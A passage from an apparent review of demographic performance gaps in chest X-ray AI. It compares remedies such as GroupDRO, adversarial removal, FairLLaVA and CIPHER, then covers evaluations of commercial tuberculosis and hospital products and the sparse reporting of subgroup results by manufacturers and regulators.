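Group reweighting gives each group the same total weight. The loss becomes 0.40, and the same improvement lowers it by 0.05. Showing the network group B's images more often has a similar effect. Worst-group training goes further and minimises the highest group loss, here 0.5. Its best-known version, GroupDRO, updates each group's weight q after every batch of images:

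q(g) ← q(g) · exp(η · L(g)), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

L(g) is the group's current loss, and η controls how quickly the weights change. Groups with high losses gain weight until the model improves on them.

Adversarial removal, the approach behind DANN, instead tries to hide the group from a second network, the adversary. The disease model minimises

L(disease) − λ · L(adversary)

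so it gains whenever the adversary does worse. The number λ sets how much this counts. If λ is very large, the model can do well by giving every patient the same score. The adversary would then learn nothing and the gap would be zero, but the AUROC would be 0.5.

#### Gaps that close because everyone does worse

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* compared ordinary training with nine alternatives in classifiers for "no finding", pneumothorax and fracture, on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. No method did significantly better than simple balancing for the worst-off group on any measure. GroupDRO did about as well as balancing, and two methods that give more weight to difficult images without using group labels produced worse models.

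With a large λ, the adversarial method and two others that penalise differences between groups' scores equalised sensitivity and false positive rates across groups. But AUROC dropped substantially, calibration got worse, and no group improved on any measure. Choosing λ by the worst-off group's AUROC led to small values, which did not close the gaps.

Yang's 2024 study seems to conflict with this, since adversarial training and GroupDRO nearly closed the age gap in missed cardiomegaly with little loss of AUROC. The results may differ because Yang's study equalised only the share of missed cases, which doesn't require the groups' ROC curves to match.

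Separate models for each group are another option, but they divide the training data. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, balanced training sometimes did better than separate models. In *Convolutional neural networks model improvements using demographics and image processing filters*, Abdullah, Rahman and Assadullah (2019) had only 521 cardiomegaly images. Their single model for all patients was 77% accurate, while the models for eight age and sex groups ranged from 63% to 75%. Separate models did help some groups on other findings, but with so few images it's hard to know which differences are real.

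#### Retraining only the last layer

*From Detection to Mitigation* (October 2025) kept a trained DenseNet-121 fixed and replaced its last layer with XGBoost, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. This meant training about 20,000 parameters instead of 8 million. The researchers chose the settings with the highest score, calculated as AUPRC minus the gaps by sex, age and race.

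The new last layer reduced gaps in AUPRC about as well as, or better than, retraining the whole network with reweighting or adversarial training. It worked best when combined with active learning, which starts with 15,000 images and repeatedly adds those with the least certain predictions. The gaps also shrank on MIMIC-CXR, whose images were not used for training.

AUPRC is a poor measure of fairness, however, because it depends on prevalence. Cardiomegaly affects 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients in CheXpert. If a model had 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate in both groups, 64% of its positive results would be correct for Black patients and 51% for White patients. Some of the original 8.7-point racial gap in AUPRC could therefore exist even if the model detected cardiomegaly equally well in both groups.

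The study also gives miss rates for effusion in women, which are easier to interpret. They fell from 15.9% to 14.9% for White women and from 15.4% to 14.3% for Black women, and rose from 13.6% to 13.9% for Asian women. The largest gap shrank from 2.3 to 1.0 points, mostly because the two worse-off groups improved. This improvement is encouraging but small, and the miss rates seem inconsistent with the study's method, because the researchers chose thresholds to catch more than 95% of effusions.

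### Models that write reports

Some newer models write a whole radiology report instead of scoring a fixed list of findings. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) adapts adversarial removal to these models. While the model learns to write reports, a small classifier learns to predict age, sex and race from the model's internal features. The training objective penalises the model for features that reveal these attributes. Developers need the attributes only during training, so a hospital can use the model without them.

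The table compares FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad, a similar model without the penalty, on MIMIC-CXR. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the findings and their locations match the radiologist's report. GREEN uses a language model to score clinically significant errors. Both run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Measure and model | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph-F1, LLaVA-Rad | 6.2 | 20.0 | 2.2 | 29.8 |
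| RadGraph-F1, FairLLaVA | 3.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 28.5 |
| GREEN, LLaVA-Rad | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 | 35.8 |
| GREEN, FairLLaVA | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 | 34.3 |

Most gaps shrank with a modest loss of quality, but the racial gap in GREEN grew. A more conventional adversarial method, which used a classifier trained in advance, did far worse, with an overall GREEN score of 9.4.

We can't tell from the overall score whether the worst-off group benefited. Patients under 45 make up only about 4% of the test set, so a ten-point change in their score would move the average by less than half a point. The test set also has just 51 studies from Hispanic patients and 77 from Asian patients, which makes the estimates of the racial gaps very uncertain.

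Bhosale's team mainly ranks models by the overall score divided by one plus the gap. This formula can favour models with low overall scores. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, has an overall GREEN score of 16.1 and a racial gap of 1.9, so it gets 5.6 on the combined measure. LLaVA-Rad gets 4.0, although its overall GREEN score is more than twice as high.

On PadChest, where the researchers trained the model again, the gaps barely changed. The age gap in GREEN went from 31.5 to 30.5 points.

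### Creating images of missing patients

If a dataset has few images of a particular kind, such as young Black patients with edema, developers could generate some. In *CIPHER*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on CheXpert Plus images and reports. They used it to create new images with a given disease, or with a given disease and patient group. They also used it to edit real images into counterfactuals, which are meant to show how an X-ray would look if only the disease or only the patient's apparent group were different.

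The team trained a DenseNet-121 to detect six findings, using equal numbers of real and synthetic images. They compared it with a network whose synthetic images were generated by specifying only the disease.

| Test data | Change in average AUROC | Reduction in age gap | Reduction in race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert Plus | +0.003 | 0.019 (21.8%) | 0.013 (32.5%) |
| MIMIC-CXR | +0.001 | 0.038 (35.8%) | 0.028 (43.7%) |

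This is one of the better results for a remedy tested at a second hospital, because the gaps in AUROC shrank there without lowering the average. From the percentages, the racial gap on MIMIC-CXR must have fallen from about 0.064 to 0.036. But the age gap is the difference between the best and worst of seven groups, so chance contributes to it. The experiment also included no bedside images.

We also can't tell whether a generator that edits an X-ray to change the patient's apparent race changes anything else, because it is still unclear how networks recognise race. The generator may also copy differences in how the hospital took the images.

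### The remedies compared

In the table, a second hospital counts as an external test only if it supplied no training images.

| Remedy | Covariates needed in training | Covariates needed in use | Effect on the worst-served group | Evidence at a second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing men and women | Sex | None | Higher AUROC for a sex with few images; some gaps remain | Larrazabal and colleagues repeated it on CheXpert; in Weng and colleagues' external test, the pneumothorax gap depended on the test data |
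| AEquity | Race | None | Better for some findings, worse for consolidation; little change with a stronger model | None reported |
| Age, sex and view as inputs | Age, sex, view | Age, sex, view | Not reported | None |
| FairREAD | Age, sex, race | Age, sex, race | Smaller gaps, partly through group thresholds | None |
| GroupDRO | The group to protect | None | No better than balancing | Same result when trained on CheXpert; no external test in that study |
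| Adversarial removal | The group to hide | None | Worse when strong enough to equalise both error rates | Smallest average gaps in Yang's external tests |
| New last layer with active learning | Age, sex, race, to choose settings | None | About one point fewer missed effusions in White and Black women, from the study's example | Smaller AUPRC gaps on MIMIC-CXR |
| FairLLaVA | Age, sex, race | None | Unclear from the overall scores | Little change on PadChest after retraining; no external test |
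| CIPHER | Age, race | None | Smaller AUROC gaps with a stable average | Smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR |

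## Do commercial products show the same gaps, and are they checked for them?

Many tests of research models relied on the models' training data or internal features. Buyers of commercial products often have access to neither, so they depend on studies that run the finished software on new images. Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) compared five commercial products for tuberculosis screening in *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)*, and one company did not disclose its software's training data.

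### Five tuberculosis products in Dhaka

Tuberculosis is a good test case because a sputum test can detect the disease without anyone reading the X-ray. Qin's team used records from 23,954 people aged 15 or over who came to three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. Everyone had a standing PA image taken on the same brand of machine and an Xpert sputum test, and 15.3% tested positive. Differences in view, scanner brand or report labels therefore can't explain the results. However, Xpert misses some cases that growing the bacteria in a laboratory would find.

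The World Health Organization (WHO) wants a test of this kind to have a sensitivity of at least 90% and a false positive rate of at most 30%. Only qXR and CAD4TB met both targets. All scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Product | AUROC | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | False positive rate there | Median score, with / without earlier tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qXR | 0.91 | 60 | 26% | 68 / 15 |
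| CAD4TB | 0.90 | 50 | 27% | 61 / 12 |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR | 0.89 | 60 | 33% | 81 / 15 |
| InferRead DR | 0.85 | 34 | 38% | 60 / 24 |
| JF CXR-1 | 0.85 | 92 | 39% | 99.6 / 69.5 |

#### Earlier tuberculosis

All five products performed significantly worse in people who had previously been treated for tuberculosis. The disease was almost equally common in people with and without earlier treatment (17% and 15%), so prevalence can't explain the large difference in scores between the two groups. Qin and colleagues attribute it to old scars, which the software has trouble distinguishing from active disease.

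The median scores allow a rough estimate of the effect on false positives. CAD4TB's median score for previously treated people (61) is above the threshold of 50, so the software would flag at least half of them. Only 17% had tuberculosis, so at least 40% of those without it would be falsely flagged. Since the overall false positive rate was 27%, the rate among everyone else could be at most 25%.

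The radiologists had a similar problem. They knew only each patient's age and sex, and they judged that 68% of images from previously treated people showed possible or likely tuberculosis, compared with 41% of images from other people. A radiologist who knew about the earlier treatment could allow for the scars, but the products received only the image. Qin's team recommends that manufacturers add basic demographic and clinical data.

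#### Age, sex and referral route

All five products also did worse in people over 60 than in either younger group. In Dhaka, tuberculosis was about half as common among people over 60 (12%) as among those aged 15 to 25 (25%), but the older people had more wrong with their chests overall. Radiologists called 18% of their images normal, compared with 52% for the youngest group.

Earlier tuberculosis probably explains little of the age gap, since 16% of people over 60 and 15% of the middle age group had been treated for it before. But the study compared patients by one covariate at a time, so it can't separate the effect of age from that of other factors that vary with it.

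Three products showed no significant difference between men and women, while Lunit INSIGHT CXR and JF CXR-1 did better in men.

Qin and colleagues' results by referral route seem inconsistent. They report that the products generally performed better in people who came on their own than in those referred by a doctor or clinic, but their discussion says AUROC was lowest in people who came on their own. They may have confused AUROC with AUPRC, which they also calculated. AUPRC tends to be lower when prevalence is lower, and only 7% of people who came on their own had tuberculosis, compared with 17% of those referred by private doctors.

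### Choosing a threshold for each programme

In March 2021, the WHO recommended allowing screening programmes to use such software in place of human readers for people over 15. It did not recommend particular products and advises programmes to set the threshold locally. The same threshold can give very different results in different products. At a threshold of 80, JF CXR-1 found 93% of the tuberculosis cases in Dhaka and InferRead DR found 35%.

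A programme can choose its threshold by first giving everyone in a pilot group both an X-ray and a sputum test, whatever the software's score. For each possible threshold, it then calculates three things:

1. the share of tuberculosis cases that the software would flag
2. the share of sputum tests that the programme would save by testing only flagged people
3. the number of people it would have to test to find one case

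Qin and colleagues found that a programme in Dhaka aiming to detect 95% of tuberculosis cases could skip 54% of its sputum tests with qXR and 41% with InferRead DR. A programme that had to cut its tests by 75% would detect 81% of cases with qXR and about 69% with InferRead DR or JF CXR-1.

A CAD4TB threshold that works in Dhaka may be too expensive to use where tuberculosis is rarer. The table applies the software's error rates in Dhaka to 10,000 people at two prevalence levels.

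| | 15.3% have tuberculosis | 1% have tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found / missed | 1,377 / 153 | 90 / 10 |
| False alarms | 2,295 | 2,683 |
| Sputum tests per case found | 2.7 | 31 |

A programme at 1% prevalence might raise the threshold to save tests, at the cost of missing more cases.

The error rates also depend on who comes to be screened. In Dhaka, 15% of the people without tuberculosis had been treated for it before. If half had been, the estimates above imply that CAD4TB's false positive rate would have been at least 32% instead of 27%. A pilot at the new site would reveal such an increase, even if nobody knew the reason for it.

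However, a new threshold can't help the software distinguish a scar from active disease. It may also do little for people with HIV, whose tuberculosis often looks unusual on an X-ray. The 2025 review *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* reports on a study in Lesotho and South Africa in which 48% of participants had HIV. At 90% sensitivity, the same major version of CAD4TB had a false positive rate of 32% there, compared with 27% in Dhaka. HIV is one possible reason for the difference, but the two groups differed in many other ways.

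### Hospital products in Denmark

Hospital software is used on more varied patients and usually reports several findings. Louis Plesner and colleagues tested four commercial products on 2,040 consecutive adult X-rays from four Danish hospitals (RSNA, *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray*, 2023). The patients' median age was 72.

The products missed about as many findings as the radiologists did but raised more false alarms. When the products reported a pneumothorax, they were right 56% to 86% of the time, compared with 96% for the radiologists. When they reported airspace disease, a pattern that pneumonia or fluid in the lungs can cause, they were right only 40% to 50% of the time.

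In Dhaka, by contrast, all five products had outperformed the radiologists. The two results don't necessarily conflict. The Danish radiologists, unlike those in Dhaka, wrote their reports during normal care and could use the patient's history and earlier images. The Dhaka products also had to detect only one disease.

False alarms for airspace disease and pneumothorax were more common on AP images than on PA images. False alarms for pleural effusion were also more common on AP images for two products, but not clearly so for a third. The fourth did not assess AP images for effusion, which excluded about a fifth of the patients. A hospital that looked only at this product's overall accuracy could easily miss that it does not assess many of the sickest patients for effusion.

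The number of other findings on the image affected accuracy even more. On images with at most one finding, the products correctly ruled out airspace disease 85% to 96% of the time. With four or more findings, this fell to 27% to 69%. All four products misclassified lung scarring in a 71-year-old man as airspace disease, much as the tuberculosis products seem to have misclassified old scars as active disease.

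If older patients have more findings, these results suggest that they would get more false alarms even if age itself made no difference. The effects of view and number of findings probably overlap too.

### Adult software on children's X-rays

Children are an extreme case of a group missing from the training data. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR on 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a German hospital. The software was trained on 262,445 images of adults, and its European clearance covers people aged 14 and over. The researchers list Lunit among their affiliations but write that the company had no part in the study's design or analysis.

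| Age | Children | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6 | 509 | 0.91 | 88% | 26% |
| 7–14 | 449 | 0.96 | 86% | 10% |

At the threshold the company recommends for adults, the software detected about the same share of abnormal images in both age groups, but it raised false alarms far more often in the younger children. One likely reason is the thymus, a gland in the upper chest that is large in young children and can look like an enlarged heart or a mass. How the images were taken may also contribute. About half of the images were AP, and the study did not compare the age groups within each view.

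Agarwal and colleagues then looked for a better threshold for children and raised it from 15 to 44.5. False alarms fell from 134 to about 58, but the number of children with a missed finding rose from 25 to 40. They describe the higher threshold as safer, which seems doubtful if the software is meant to catch disease that a busy doctor might overlook. They also chose the threshold using the same children they tested it on, so it would probably do slightly worse on new patients.

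Hospitals may not know whether a product is suitable for children. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) reports that only 4.4% of AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are labeled for children. Nearly 60% of the official statements of what a device is for give no information about patient age.

### What buyers can find out

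The largest recent review of this evidence found that most studies of commercial radiology software don't report how it performs in different patient groups. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) examined 545 studies published between 2010 and November 2024, covering 252 products. Of these studies, 392 (72%) described their patients by sex, age group or race, but only 77 (14%) gave both the number of patients in each group and the software's performance in it.

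Of the 79 studies of chest X-ray software, 24 reported results for at least one kind of patient group, a higher share than average. Race was the least reported covariate. Only eight of all 545 studies gave both patient numbers and performance by race or ethnicity.

Reporting has not clearly improved over time. The odds that a study included results by group rose by an estimated 4% a year, but the 95% interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Manufacturer-funded studies were about as likely as others to include such results, though that interval was also wide.

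Missing subgroup results matter because an overall figure can't rule out a large gap between groups. Walston and colleagues calculate that software with an overall sensitivity of 84% could have a sensitivity of only 66% in women, if women make up 47% of the patients and the software finds every case in men. Such an extreme gap is unlikely, and strictly the calculation should use women's share of the patients with the disease rather than their share of all patients.

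Collecting results from old studies would only partly solve the problem. Walston's team estimates that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets have too few patients to compare men and women. They require at least 139 tuberculosis cases of each sex, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 5 percentage points. With that many cases, the difference between the sexes would still be uncertain by about 7 points, so some of the datasets that meet this requirement could still be too small to reveal a gap that matters.

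Regulators' files often lack information on patient subgroups. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory affairs, describes a study of about 900 AI devices that the FDA had allowed on the market, three quarters of them for radiology. Manufacturers had reported a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices. Of those studies, 29% included information on sex subgroups and 23% on age subgroups.

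*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) found no performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the 20 products it covered that were approved in Japan. Three of these products had separate figures for different makes of scanner. One of the three, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE equipment and 69% on Canon equipment.

Walston and colleagues explain that FDA clearance and the European CE mark show only that a product performs adequately for its intended use. Approval therefore doesn't show that the product works equally well for all of a hospital's patients. The evidence that manufacturers submit for approval also doesn't have to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A hospital that wants to know how a product performs in its older patients or on its bedside images will often have to test this itself.

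### From wrong answers to harmed patients

The gaps in these studies are differences in error rates. They would harm patients if, for example, a missed case led to later treatment. In Dhaka, the products scored the images retrospectively, after everyone had had a sputum test, so the cases they missed did not delay anyone's treatment.

The other evaluations don't show that patients were harmed either. Plesner warned that too many false alarms would lead to unnecessary scans, radiation and costs, but the Danish study measured the false alarms, not their effects on patients. Agarwal's team didn't measure effects on patients either, but compared the software's answers with radiologists' diagnoses.

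Studies that could detect harm are rare across medical AI. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. The lack of evidence of harm is therefore not very reassuring.

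To show that unequal errors harm one group, researchers would have to compare each group's outcomes with and without the software. The result would depend on what the software replaces. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* describes a study in Karachi in which software-based triage cut costs by 19% to 37% and prevented 3% to 4% more loss of healthy life than relying on sputum tests. If previously treated patients benefited less than others, the software would have widened a gap without necessarily making anyone worse off. But those patients could be worse off if a clinic used the same software to replace a doctor who knew their history.
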